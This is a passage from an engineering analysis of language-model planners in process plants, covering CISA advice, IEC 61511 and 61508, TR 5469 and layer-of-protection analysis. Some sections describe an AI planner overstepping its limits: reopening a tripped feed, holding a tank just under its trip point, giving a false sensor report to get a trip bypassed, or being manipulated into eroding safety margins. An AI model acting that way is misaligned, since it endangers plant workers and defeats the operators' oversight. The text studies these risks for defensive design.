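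Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R already sell coding assistants with their engineering software. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) see language models in control engineering as a way to extend what engineers can do rather than replace them, and these products fit that role.

A compiler checks whether a program is valid code, not whether it suits the plant. If the new program for the tank omits the rule that blocks the feed while the agitator is stopped, it will still compile, and the tank could run normally for months because the agitator rarely stops. When the agitator does stop, reactant collects in an unmixed layer, which reacts all at once when an operator restarts the agitator. Closing the feed at 95 °C would do little to slow the reaction because the reactant is already in the tank. An engineer might catch the omission by testing the program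 against the plant's interlock list, but only if the list includes that rule.

### Moving the valve directly

Researchers have also put language models inside the control loop. *From Detection to Action* describes an earlier experiment with an industrial temperature-control task. At every step, the model received the objective, some examples of past readings and actions, and the current sensor values, and returned a thermostat or fan setting.

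Alhazmi regards such trials as small feasibility demonstrations. With a language model in the loop, there is no proof that the loop will remain stable, no upper limit on the model's response time and no guarantee that it will respect the plant's limits. If the model controlled the tank's cooling valve and its server stopped responding, the valve would stay at its last position while the reaction continued. A single wrong answer could also close the valve. The plant seems to have little to gain, since the standard control formula already does this job in milliseconds on cheap hardware.

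### What government agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is the most specific official advice on AI in plants. It matches established and possible uses to the levels of the Purdue model:

| Level | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Supplying data to train predictive models or to reveal unusual readings |
| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state |
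| 2, local supervision | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance needs and giving operators recommendations |
| 4 and 5, business networks | Improving workflows, including with agents and language models, and analysing plant data alongside business data |

CISA associates levels 0 to 3 mainly with predictive machine learning, which learns to forecast a quantity or recognise a pattern. The language models at levels 4 and 5 might work on data exported from the plant. CISA writes that these models can invent plausible but false information, so they "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for industrial systems.

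The guidance does not explain exactly where a safety decision begins. Closing the feed at 95 °C is clearly a safety decision, and choosing between 79 and 80 °C to improve the product usually isn't. Responding to the alarm at 88 °C is harder to classify. If the company counts the operator's response as one of the tank's safeguards, a model that takes over that response is arguably making safety decisions, even though the trip remains in place.

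For active control, CISA advises companies to limit what AI does without a human in the loop, citing safety and response time. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA does not ban AI from acting without a human, but Alhazmi's arrangement would be hard to reconcile with its advice. Where an AI system only makes recommendations, CISA suggests passing them through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes.

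CISA also prefers the plant to push data out to the AI system, ideally through a one-way link, so that the AI system has no permanent route into the control network. An adviser can work this way, with the operator typing in any change. A planner that writes setpoints itself must either have a route back to the controllers or run inside the control network. Letting a model write setpoints instead of only advising therefore changes the plant's exposure to attack as well as the model's authority.

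If the AI system fails or performs below a set threshold, the plant should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. On the tank, disconnecting the planner might leave its last setpoint in force, so the fallback should also restore a known setpoint, such as 80 °C, and alert the operator to the change.

CISA recommends testing on separate equipment before any trial in production, and logging the AI system's actions under its own identity. It also advises companies to ask first whether an established technique would be enough. The guidance is voluntary and does not override existing legal duties, such as those under national safety law.

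Later official guidance deals with AI agents more generally. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with CISA and four other agencies, covers the risks of agents and ways to secure them. It recommends introducing agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that CISA, NIST and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for handling incidents with rogue AI agents.

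### Advice or authority

Programmed rules don't cover every fault, and a person takes time to approve a response. Supporters of giving language models more authority can cite both problems, but the evidence that a language model solves them is weaker than Alhazmi's perfect score suggests.

The scripted table of rules did as well as the language model because, in every scenario where the basic controls tripped the plant, a ready-made control function could have prevented the trip. Alhazmi acknowledges that faults without such a remedy would be a harder test. The language model's better diagnoses are a reason to expect it to do well on those faults, but the diagnoses would also be useful to an operator.

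The argument about delay applies mainly to faults that are too fast for a person but slow enough for a language model. The tank's cooling failure is probably too fast for both, and a programmed rule that cuts the feed at 90 °C would respond almost at once. Fouling develops over days or weeks, so an operator has time to consider a proposal. The strongest case for automatic action may be a large upset with dozens of alarms, when an operator could take half an hour to get to a proposal that normally needs one minute.

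Requiring human approval would also have given an operator a chance to stop the needless interventions. When GLM-5.2 began the changes that drained the stripper, the reactor pressure was normal and the plant was not approaching any limit, so an operator looking at the same screen would have had good reason to reject them.

The operator might not have refused, especially after accepting many good proposals. Misra and colleagues warn that confident but wrong advice can feed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over other evidence, and that operators may ignore correct advice if it sounds unsure. CISA adds that people who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skills to run the plant by hand.

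A model that only gives advice therefore has more authority than the label suggests. It is also unclear how much protection human approval provides. Alhazmi did not compare the language model with human operators, and Misra and colleagues say that trust and attention must be studied with real operators.

In the meantime, companies can follow CISA's suggestion to train staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what they can see and hear at the equipment. If a model flags the tank's temperature reading as wrong, the operator can compare the reading with the trip's own sensor before deciding whether to leave the feed on.

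## What must stay outside the model's reach

An operator can check a doubtful temperature against the trip's own sensor, but the check is of little use if the planner, or an intruder who has taken it over, can change both readings. IEC 61511 already contains most of the rules needed to prevent this. Its committee wrote them for ordinary controllers, but they apply fairly well to a planner.

### Which edition applies

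The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 2003. India adopted it unchanged, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009) reproduces all of Part 1, which contains the requirements. The guidance in Part 2, IEC (2003), is also public. The IEC replaced the first edition with a second in 2016 and amended it in 2017. According to the foreword of IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), which combines the second edition and its amendment, the new edition expanded the rules on counting the BPCS as protection and added a security risk assessment.

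In February, IEC (2026) began selling a bundle named "IEC 61511:2026", but it is not a third edition of the standard. Its Part 1 is still the 2016 text with the 2017 amendment, and its guidance, IEC (2016), is also the second edition. A third edition has been under discussion since at least 2018, when a standards panel covered by Control Global invited engineers to contribute.

The rules on the BPCS changed between editions of the standard. The 2016 column below follows Kenexis, whose president reads the clauses aloud in a 2025 podcast and has worked on the American committee for the standard since 1994.

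| Subject | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction claimed for a BPCS layer | Below 10 (9.4.2) | 10 or less (9.3.2) |
| BPCS layers in one accident scenario | No set number | Two, or one if the BPCS started the event (9.3.4) |
| Independence of those layers | General rule only (9.5) | Separate from the cause and from each other (9.3.5) |
| Assessment of common causes | 9.5 | 9.4 |

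### Sharing out the risk

In both editions, the team that reviews the hazards also works out how much the risk must fall. It then allocates that reduction to layers of protection, which engineers usually draw as onion skins around the process. For the tank, the innermost layer is the BPCS with its cooling loop. The next layers prevent a release and consist of the operator's response to an alarm, the SIF and the relief valve. The layers beyond those limit the damage with measures such as water sprays, and the outermost are the site's emergency team and then the public fire brigade.

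The safety instrumented function (SIF) has to supply whatever risk reduction the other layers don't provide, and that amount determines its safety integrity level (SIL). IEC notes that companies tend to rely on a SIF only where a safer design or another technology has difficulties, as with some heat-releasing reactions. A company that chooses instruments over a relief valve should expect the regulator to ask why.

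The basic process control system (BPCS) can count as a protection layer, but only for a risk reduction of up to 10, or a probability of failure on demand (PFD) no better than 0.1. The cap exists because companies don't have to design a BPCS to IEC 61511. Under the 2003 text, a company that wants more credit must build the BPCS to the standard. Where a BPCS failure could cause the hazard, the company may not assume that an ordinary BPCS fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

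Kenexis uses a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, to explain the limit on the number of layers. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The SIS would cut off the fuel, but restarting the furnace takes a long time. Some companies therefore delay the shutdown slightly and program the BPCS to turn the burner down to a minimum flame first. The BPCS also displays an alarm for hot tubes.

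If the flow control loop fails, the cause is in the BPCS along with both protections, the alarm and the minimum-flame function. Clause 9.3.4 then allows the company to count only one of the protections. In practice that would have to be the alarm, because the minimum-flame function normally uses the same flow sensor as the failed loop. If a pump outside the BPCS fails instead, the company can count both.

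Allowing two functions in one BPCS is a compromise, since strict independence would permit only one. Kenexis defends it with fault trees, which calculate how component failures combine. Two functions can together reduce risk by a factor of 100 if they share only the BPCS's central processor, so each needs its own sensor, input card, output card and valve. Adding a third cannot raise the factor to 1,000, because a failure of the shared processor would disable all three.

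A standby controller doesn't solve this. It takes over only if the system detects that the main controller has failed, and the two share parts such as the backplane and the diagnostic software. Kenexis contrasts this with a redundant safety PLC, whose processors all do the work continuously and compare results.

The team must assess common causes of failure across the protection layers, not just in the BPCS. It must consider how independent, different and far apart the layers are, and what could disable several at once. For example, the same deposit can clog a relief valve and a pressure sensor on the same vessel.

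### A planner is part of control

A planner that writes setpoints works as part of the BPCS. If it raises the feed and the temperature together and the reaction speeds up, the BPCS has started the event. The company can then count at most one BPCS protection. A PLC rule that cuts the feed at 90 °C might qualify, provided it has its own sensor and the planner cannot alter the rule. If the company counts that rule, it cannot also count the 88 °C alarm on the operator's screen.

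For the alarm, IEC requires a documented response, enough time to carry it out, a trained operator, and a sensor whose failure could not cause the upset. A planner adds a complication not foreseen in the guidance, because if the operator asks it what the alarm means, the response depends on the system that may have caused the problem.

Neither the 2003 text nor Kenexis's account of the 2016 clauses mentions language models, so it is unclear whether the planner itself could be credited with reducing risk. If a cooling pump fails, the planner is not the cause, and a risk reduction factor of 10 requires only nine successes in ten. Alhazmi's 39 successful runs might seem more than enough.

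The other conditions that Kenexis lists for an independent layer are difficult for a language model to meet. The protection must be specific to the hazard, open to audit, tested at suitable intervals, secure against tampering and subject to change control. A cloud model that its provider can update without notice would be hard to keep under change control, and a model that text in a maintenance note can redirect would be hard to secure. Credit for a fixed PLC rule would be much easier to justify. Unless a company can meet every condition, it should treat the planner as a possible cause of accidents and give it no credit for preventing them.

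### What the planner must have no means to change

Under the 2003 edition's test of independence, neither a failure of a non-safety function nor programming access to one may be able to cause a dangerous failure of a SIF. Applying this to a planner means checking every command, file and login it can use, including those nobody intended it to use. The detailed rules below come from clause 11 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text. The 2016 edition keeps the same main headings in that clause, but a company designing a plant today has to work from that edition's exact wording.

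The SIS logic must be protected first because everything else depends on it. Operators' screens must not allow changes to the SIS program, and a planner should have no more access than an operator. Engineers who change the program must revisit the affected design steps and verify them again. A planner that edited one line to stop a false trip would bypass this process.

Trip settings need the same protection, with one exception. In batch plants, the SIS may use different settings for different recipes, and the standard allows an operator to select the recipe from the normal interface. If the tank also made a second product with a trip at 110 °C, a planner that selected that product would raise the trip by 15 degrees, even without direct access to the trip settings. The standard calls for confirmation that the SIS has received the right selection. If the plant uses a planner, a person should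 make that selection.

The standard requires a key lock or a password on bypass switches. A key lock is better because a planner that searches plant documents may find a written password. IEC also suggests keeping bypass alarms separate from the BPCS, which would prevent a planner that sorts alarms from hiding one. Engineers can also force an input, which makes the logic solver use a typed value instead of the sensor's reading. This has much the same effect as a bypass, so the planner must not be able to do it either.

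The standard normally requires a trip to latch until someone resets it by hand. A planner with access to the reset could defeat the latch by reopening the tank's feed as soon as the temperature fell. It might do so repeatedly if it were instructed to minimise lost production.

Safety sensors must be write-protected so that nobody can change a smart transmitter remotely by mistake, unless a safety review permits an exception. The review should not permit one for the planner. Sharing a sensor between control and protection is also risky. IEC describes a level sensor that fails low. The controller responds by opening the inlet valve, the vessel overfills, and the trip does nothing because it relies on the same reading. According to the guidance, sharing is hard to justify even at SIL 1, and systems at SIL 2 and above should normally have separate sensors and valves.

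If control and protection share a valve, the SIS must be able to override the BPCS by releasing the air at the valve. The tank has two valves in its feed line, so a planner can adjust one while only the trip controls the other.

The safety engineering workstation is the computer from which engineers program the SIS. Someone with full access to it could change the logic, the trip settings and the bypasses in one session. Under the standard, such equipment may need to be disconnected during normal operation and must not be used as an operator's screen. A coding assistant like the one Kersting and Benndorf describe, which can load programs onto a PLC, should therefore run on a different machine.

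Emergency stops have to work without the logic solver, and IEC's guidance adds that they may also be independent of the basic process control system (BPCS). An exception is possible where the equipment must shut down in a particular order. Otherwise, the emergency stop button should still work when every computer in the plant has failed. A language-model planner needs no connection to the button because it can request a shutdown through the normal controls.

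Relief valves and rupture discs, which are thin plates that burst at a set pressure, are the easiest to protect. *CYBER and IEC61511* (de Salis, 2021) points out that a cyberattack cannot reach them, whereas an attacker can falsify both an alarm and the readings the operator would use to check it. The model must also be unable to operate any remotely controlled valve between the tank and its relief valve, since closing it would cut off the protection, or to make recipe changes that could overwhelm the relief valve.

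De Salis, who helps to write IEC 61511, says clause 8.2.4 of the current edition makes a security assessment compulsory. The assessment has to be qualitative because there is too little data to estimate the probability of an attack. De Salis lists the safeguards against each major accident and marks those an attacker could reach over a network. The same exercise would work for a language-model planner.

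One of de Salis's examples needs revising for that purpose, though. De Salis describes an operator adding the wrong amount of catalyst as an error that no cyberattack could cause. If a planner writes the operator's instructions, an attacker who controls the planner could cause that error.

### Letting data out of the safety system

The planner can still read data from the SIS. The standard allows the SIS and the BPCS to exchange operating information as long as the exchange cannot compromise a safety function. In the simplest arrangement, data flows only out of the SIS.

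For a single sensor, engineers can install an isolator, which copies the transmitter's current to the BPCS without letting the BPCS affect the original. The BPCS can then compare the trip sensor's temperature reading with its own and raise an alarm if they differ. If the SIS has three sensors, IEC suggests that the BPCS could use the middle reading for control. One faulty sensor would then not feed a false reading to the control loop, and the trip would have to act less often.

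For larger amounts of data, plants use a digital link, which can be made read-only by a setting or by hardware. On a link using Modbus, a simple and widely used industrial protocol, the same connection can carry both reads and writes, and a setting determines which ones the SIS accepts. Anyone who can change that setting can allow writes. A hardware one-way link has a transmitter on the SIS side and only a receiver on the other, so it cannot carry anything back to the SIS, including a request to resend a lost message.

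The safety instrumented system must keep protecting the plant when the link fails. The planner must also detect when the data stops. Otherwise it may treat the last temperature it received as the current one.

### Separate or integrated systems

How much of this separation a plant gets depends on which control and safety systems it buys. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) sorts these systems into four designs. The last column of the table applies each design to a planner that can write to the BPCS.

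| Design | What control and safety share | What keeps the planner away from the SIS |
|---|---|---|
| Separate (air-gapped) | No data connection | There is no network path |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | The direction and settings of the link |
| Integrated | A network, sometimes an engineering workstation | Firewalls, access controls and separate controllers |
| Common | The logic solver, in some cases even its processor | Divisions inside the controller |

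In 2017, the association described air-gapped systems as a legacy design. Integrated systems were spreading, but few plants used a common logic solver.

Integration can cut costs. De Salis notes that a manufacturer can make one type of PLC more cheaply than two, and that the plant can keep fewer spare parts. There are also safety arguments for integration. According to the 61508 Association, common designs can offer better diagnostics. An integrated supplier also has to deal with shared faults explicitly, for instance by building different hardware or software into the two halves, and an outside body certifies the result, whereas a company that buys from two suppliers tends to assume that their products will not fail together. IEC adds that staff make fewer maintenance mistakes with equipment they already know.

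Most of the arguments against integrating control and safety concern what happens after installation. The same people may design, modify and maintain both systems, and so repeat their mistakes in each. Engineers change a basic process control system (BPCS) far more often than a safety instrumented system (SIS), and a shared workstation makes it easier to change the wrong system. The association also expects integration to increase the risk of a cyberattack. In a common design, control and safety occupy the same part of the network and their programs may run on the same processor, which makes it harder to show that they are independent.

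De Salis also doubts the saving on spares, and describes a weekend repair at a British plant in which an engineer replaced a failed safety controller with one from another manufacturer that had the same SIL certificate. A week later, a government inspector asked how the engineer had adjusted the interval between proof tests, but the engineer hadn't realised it needed adjusting.

A calculation in IEC's guidance shows the benefit of building a second safety system with different technology. A software-based SIS with redundant parts has a PFD of about 0.0003, which reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two of them would theoretically reduce it by a factor of over 10 million, but that figure isn't credible because the same specification error or blocked pipe could defeat both. IEC suggests pairing the first system with a simple one made from a switch, relays and a single valve. The simple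 system reduces risk by a factor of only 130, so the theoretical total falls to about 430,000. That figure is still optimistic, but the two systems have fewer ways to fail together.

Integrated designs can meet the standard, and many plants will not replace one just to try a planner. Under the association's advice, they can give the SIS its own workstation and its own network zone behind a firewall, and have different people engineer the control and safety halves. De Salis warns against treating zones as safeguards in themselves, since a zone mainly shows how far an intruder could get. For a common controller, the simplest precaution is to give the planner no write access to it.

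### Optimiser and protector

Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that no autonomous system should both optimise a plant and protect it. Operators, sensors and controllers can all be wrong, so engineers don't let a controller serve as its own last protection. An AI system can be wrong too, and an attacker may be able to cause its errors deliberately while it appears to work normally. The system may therefore advise, coordinate and optimise, but it must not be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings, or to suppress or bypass a safety function.

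Koelemij also claims that risk comes from a model's authority rather than its capability. On this view, even a model that understands reactors perfectly is harmless if it can't change anything, but a mediocre model that can write setpoints may cause harm.

Taken literally, the rule against combining control and protection is stricter than IEC 61511. The minimum-flame function on the fired heater is protection inside the control system, and the standard allows it to be credited with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. The standard calls for an independent system to provide any larger reduction. The rule works better if it applies only to the last protection against a serious accident, where Koelemij's position matches the standard.

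The claim about authority is harder to accept as it stands. A more capable model gives more convincing advice, so operators may check it less before following it. The model may also find uses for its access that the designers missed, such as the recipe selection that changes the trip point. Greater capability widens the gap between what a planner is permitted to do and what it can bring about. Koelemij accepts part of this, writing that advice can influence the process through the people who act on it. The article is an argument from engineering principle and reports no incident or experiment, so it cannot show how large any of these effects are.

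A planner whose only link to the SIS is read-only cannot alter the trip, but it can still affect how well the trip protects the plant.

A language-model planner can persuade a technician to bypass a safety trip by giving a false report about the trip's sensor. A second person who has not seen the planner's explanation could check the sensor before anyone approves the bypass.

The data is also useful to an attacker who has taken over the planner, because it shows when a function is out of service for testing. A well-behaved planner needs the same information to avoid pushing the process during the test. One option is for the PLC to narrow the permitted setpoints whenever a bypass is active, so that the limits don't depend on the planner.

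The most important connection between the two systems is the process itself. Koelemij describes a manipulated system that moves setpoints a little at a time, delays maintenance and lowers the priority of alarms. Each step looks reasonable, but together they use up the margin between normal operation and an accident. This could also happen without an attacker. A planner told to increase output could learn from the link that the tank trips at 95 °C and hold it at 94 °C, where a small disturbance would trip it.

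The trip would then face far more demands than its designers expected. IEC's guidance lists uncontrolled changes to the BPCS as a cause of extra demands on the SIS. The safety specification has to state the assumed sources and frequency of demands, so after connecting a planner, a company can count how often the trip acts and compare that with the assumed frequency. If the designers allowed for one demand in ten years and the trip acts three times in the first six months, the company should remove the planner's access to setpoints until it knows why.

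## Whether a learned model may perform a safety function

A read-only link keeps a planner from changing the tank's safety instrumented system (SIS). A bolder design would put a learned model inside the SIS. The logic solver would run a model that combines temperature, pressure, cooling flow and agitator torque, and closes the feed valve when it detects the start of a runaway. It might act earlier than the fixed trip, which only compares one temperature with 95 °C, or detect the missing agitator blades. But to claim a safety integrity level (SIL) for the model, the company would have to convince an independent assessor that it works.

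### What an assessor needs to see

The failure rates used to calculate a trip's PFD mostly describe random hardware failures. Software, which doesn't wear out, has systematic failures: it fails because someone made a mistake in it, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, states that nobody can in general put a probability on such failures. A developer may still claim the SIL after meeting all the standard's requirements, which cover how people specify, design, test and change the system. The claim for software therefore depends largely on evidence about its development.

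It is hard to produce that evidence for a learned model. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 explains why, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it in full. With ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do, then trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. In machine learning, the training data largely take the place of the specification. If a model must detect every pedestrian on a road, for example, it is hard to define all the cases, which include people in wheelchairs.

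Engineers also like to test each safeguard separately. But if they add training examples of a fouled cooling jacket to the tank's model, its response to a failed agitator may change too, so they have to test everything again. Test coverage is also a problem, because most learned models aren't structured like the task they perform. The code of an ordinary program roughly is, so testers know where to look.

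A general-purpose language model is harder still to assess, because its developer trained it on text that has little to do with this tank and that the plant usually cannot inspect. Switching off the model's built-in randomness would only partly solve the problem of its varying output. TR 5469 notes that a model's output can seem random even when the algorithm is deterministic. A small change in the input can produce a very different answer, so a correct response at 95.0 °C is weak evidence that the response at 95.1 °C will be correct.

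An alternative is to treat the model as a black box and measure how often it fails. If it handles $n$ independent demands without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that its PFD is below $p$ once

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad n \ge \frac{3}{p}$$

That means about 30 successes for the weakest SIL 1 claim, 300 for SIL 2 and 3,000 for SIL 3. A simulator could run that many tests in a few days. Alhazmi's planner was tested in only 15 runs in which basic control would have tripped the plant, so its perfect score would not support even a SIL 1 claim.

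Designing valid tests is harder than doing the calculations. The tests have to resemble the demands the real plant will produce, including those nobody has thought of, and the results apply only to the exact model tested. TR 5469 accepts failure-rate targets where absolute proof is impossible, provided that the developer can justify them. An engineer can look up a valve's failure rate in a handbook, but there is no comparable figure for a language model, whose failure rate would differ for every plant and every prompt.

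### Sorting AI by its role

TR 5469 gives an example scheme that classifies an AI system in two ways. One is by usage level, which describes what the system does in relation to the safety function. The last column of the table below applies each level to the tank.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A model closes the feed valve |
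| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model looks for drift in the trip's sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model drafts a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A planner changes setpoints, and so how often the trip must act |
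| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A model studies exported records |

The technology class describes how far known methods can show that the system is safe. Existing safety standards are enough for class I, which can include a simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. For class II, developers need extra methods, such as additional testing, to cover what the standards leave out. No known methods are enough for class III. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models will probably fall into class II or III. A small network that only recognises people in camera images might reach class II, but a general-purpose language model probably belongs in class III.

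According to TR 5469, no adequate methods are known for class III at any level from A1 to C. This affects the planner as well as a model inside the SIS, because the planner can change how often a safety system has to act, which the report gives as an example of level C. The report contains guidance rather than requirements, so a company may still run a planner. But the company would have no recognised way to show that the planner itself is safe enough, and would have to base its case on the independent layers around it.

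Level D is open to every class and is the only level at which the scheme allows a model to keep learning in operation. A planner that writes setpoints would be unlikely to qualify for Level D, because it can still raise the tank's temperature toward 95 °C.

### What IEC 61508 says, and what is about to change

The software part of the current edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, rates design techniques for each SIL. It makes no recommendation for or against "artificial intelligence – fault correction" at SIL 1, and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. A developer can still use the technique at those higher levels by justifying it to the assessor. The entry is a poor guide to a model that decides when to trip, because it concerns fault correction and predates modern deep learning. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the entry is under review, and some other safety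 standards forbid AI outright.

The draft third edition uses the technology classes instead. Its scope covers class I software, and class II software if the developer also meets the requirements of a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not include class III software. According to a note, the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a language model running on a SIL 2 computer, but the rating would cover only the computer.

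The final vote on the general requirements closed on 13 November 2026, as did the vote on the software part, according to IEC (2026), which still lists the edition of the general requirements as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

TS 22440 is further behind. BSI, Britain's standards body, says it is needed because existing general safety standards do not fully address AI, which makes adoption difficult for industry. According to the record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, ended on 11 April 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists Part 1, which will contain the requirements, as a project on its page *Artificial intelligence*. The new IEC 61508 could therefore come out before the specification that class II developers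 need in order to use it.

### Europe's rule for machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, counts software as a safety component if a manufacturer sells it separately to perform a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories of product that a third party must assess before sale. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", so their manufacturers cannot simply declare that they comply. The rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz (2023), which makes safety equipment.

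The regulation does not define "self-evolving". In ordinary English, a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory does not evolve. Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, describes a broader reading that counts training as evolution, so most machine-learning components would need the stricter assessment. The blog's reading is not authoritative, but a manufacturer whose model no longer learns would be wise to ask an assessment body before relying on the narrow reading.

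The regulation covers machinery, which it defines mainly as linked parts, at least one of which moves, so it applies more clearly to a press or a robot cell than to the tank's feed trip. It may also matter to a factory that connects a planner to a machine it already owns. That change can count as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee it and it creates a hazard that calls for new guards or protective devices. Whoever makes such a modification takes on a manufacturer's duties.

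### Using a model to write the rule

A company can avoid many of these difficulties by using the model only during design. For the tank, a language model might read the hazard study and propose that the SIS close the feed if the temperature exceeds 95 °C or the agitator's torque drops too low. Engineers would check the rule, test it and load it into the safety PLC. The assessor could examine a rule of one or two lines, and the trip would keep working even if the model's provider went out of business.

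Errors can still get through. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025) identify risks in the tool's behaviour and in how engineers work with it. They recommend validation and training, but say that researchers still need to measure how well these work. The new edition of IEC 61508 will add requirements for software tools that engineers use during development.

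Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, built a prototype along these lines for a robot that shares its workspace with people. During design, they prompted a language model to act as a senior safety expert and interpret ISO 13849, a safety standard for machine controls. The model extracted the quantities that matter, and the pipeline combined them into a condition that must hold while the robot runs at normal or reduced speed:

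$$d(t) \ge v_{\max}\,T_{\text{stop}} + 1.5\,d_{\text{brake}}$$

Here $d(t)$ is the distance between person and robot, $v_{\max}$ is their maximum relative speed, $T_{\text{stop}}$ is the delay between the camera and the stop signal, and $d_{\text{brake}}$ is the robot's longest braking distance. Fixed code checks the condition at run time. It slows the robot when someone enters a warning zone and stops it when they come closer.

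The formula seems to leave too little room for a person who keeps walking while the robot brakes. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second and brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds, covering 20 centimetres, while a person walks toward it at 1.6 metres a second. With a delay of 0.058 seconds, the formula requires a gap of about 45 centimetres, but together they would close about 99 centimetres before the robot stopped. An engineer who checked the formula against a few cases like this would probably catch the problem. The paper calls for engineering verification of the model's output, but does not report how often the output was right.

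The hardware consists of two identical low-cost computers, each of which processes camera images and can stop the robot independently. They exchange regular "heartbeat" messages and monitor each other's voltages. Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, Huang and colleagues measured an average delay of 35 to 40 milliseconds and a maximum of 58, which does not rule out longer delays.

They also introduced faults on purpose:

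| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Heartbeat stops | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The second computer continues monitoring while the first restarts. The two-second wait for a sensor fault is meant to avoid false alarms. It is acceptable only if the other camera still has a clear view, since a person can walk more than three metres in that time.

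The language model plays no part at run time, but the prototype still has a learned model in its safety function. A neural network finds the person in the image, and the fixed rule checks the distance calculated from its output. If the network misses someone behind a pallet, the rule has no distance to check. The published tests measure speed and fault detection, but not how often the network misses a person. Two computers running the same network could also miss the same person. TR 5469 recommends making redundant models differ, for instance by using different training data or types of sensor.

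Huang and colleagues present the design as a path toward Category 3 and performance level d under ISO 13849, but they do not claim certification. Category 3 requires that no single fault disable the safety function, and level d is the second highest of five performance levels.

### Adding a layer or replacing one

The case for learned perception is that simple sensors miss a lot. Huang and colleagues call them "semantically blind" because a distance sensor cannot distinguish a trained operator from an intruder, or normal work from someone falling toward the robot. Around the tank, a learned model might detect a leaking flange on camera. A fixed rule can't protect against a hazard that nobody can describe with a few measurements.

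The prototype's results on such tasks are weak so far. The researchers scored them by the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detection of unusual objects averaged 0.68 across three datasets, with a low of 0.45 on one, and detection of unusual behaviour averaged 0.75. The tests ran on a workstation, not on the robot's own computers. Better models may well improve the scores, but an assessor would still need evidence of how often the system misses hazards at the chosen alarm setting, which an average score does not provide.

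Opponents accept that a learned model may add a layer of protection, but not that it may replace a proven one. Koelemij's rule that AI must not suppress a safety function sets much the same limit, and CISA's warning about language models and safety decisions is stricter. TR 5469 describes designs in which a conventional back-up takes over, or a conventional supervisor keeps the AI within safe limits. On the tank, the camera's model could have the power to close the feed valve but not to hold it open. The 95 °C trip would then work as before, however badly the model performed.

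An added layer can also shut the plant down unnecessarily. If the model classified one image per second and raised a false alarm once in a million images, it would cause about 32 false shutdowns a year. Easton's pressure protection system, by comparison, was expected to cause one about every eleven years. Requiring several alarming images in a row would reduce false shutdowns, but a patch of steam that looks like a leak can last for minutes. For most plants it would make more sense to start with an alarm that an operator checks, and to record what the model catches and misses.

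With robots, it is harder to keep cameras as an addition to existing safeguards rather than a replacement, because companies often have a commercial reason to install them so that they can remove the fence. A camera inside a fenced cell is an extra layer of protection, but once the fence is gone, the people beside the robot depend on the camera. The company then needs the same quality of evidence for it as for any other safety function.

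## How a language model changes the risk calculation

A language-model planner that stays outside the safety instrumented system (SIS) does not need its own safety integrity level (SIL). But any bad setpoint it sends can cause a demand on the SIS, and process engineers already have a method for calculating how many demands a plant can tolerate.

The method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). AIChE's process-safety centre developed it in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow, according to Chambers (2020) in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*. It became the recommended method for British fuel storage sites after petrol vapour from an overfilled tank exploded at the Buncefield terminal in 2005.

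### From causes to a yearly frequency

A LOPA covers one accident at a time, in this case the tank bursting. The team works through five steps:

1. Set a target, which is the highest yearly frequency of the accident that the company will accept.
2. List the initiating events that could lead to it, and estimate how often each one happens.
3. For each event, list the protection layers that would still work, with the PFD of each.
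4. Multiply the event's frequency by those PFDs.
5. Add up the results for all the events and compare the total with the target.

As a formula, the accident frequency is

$$f = \sum_i f_i \prod_j \mathrm{PFD}_{ij}$$

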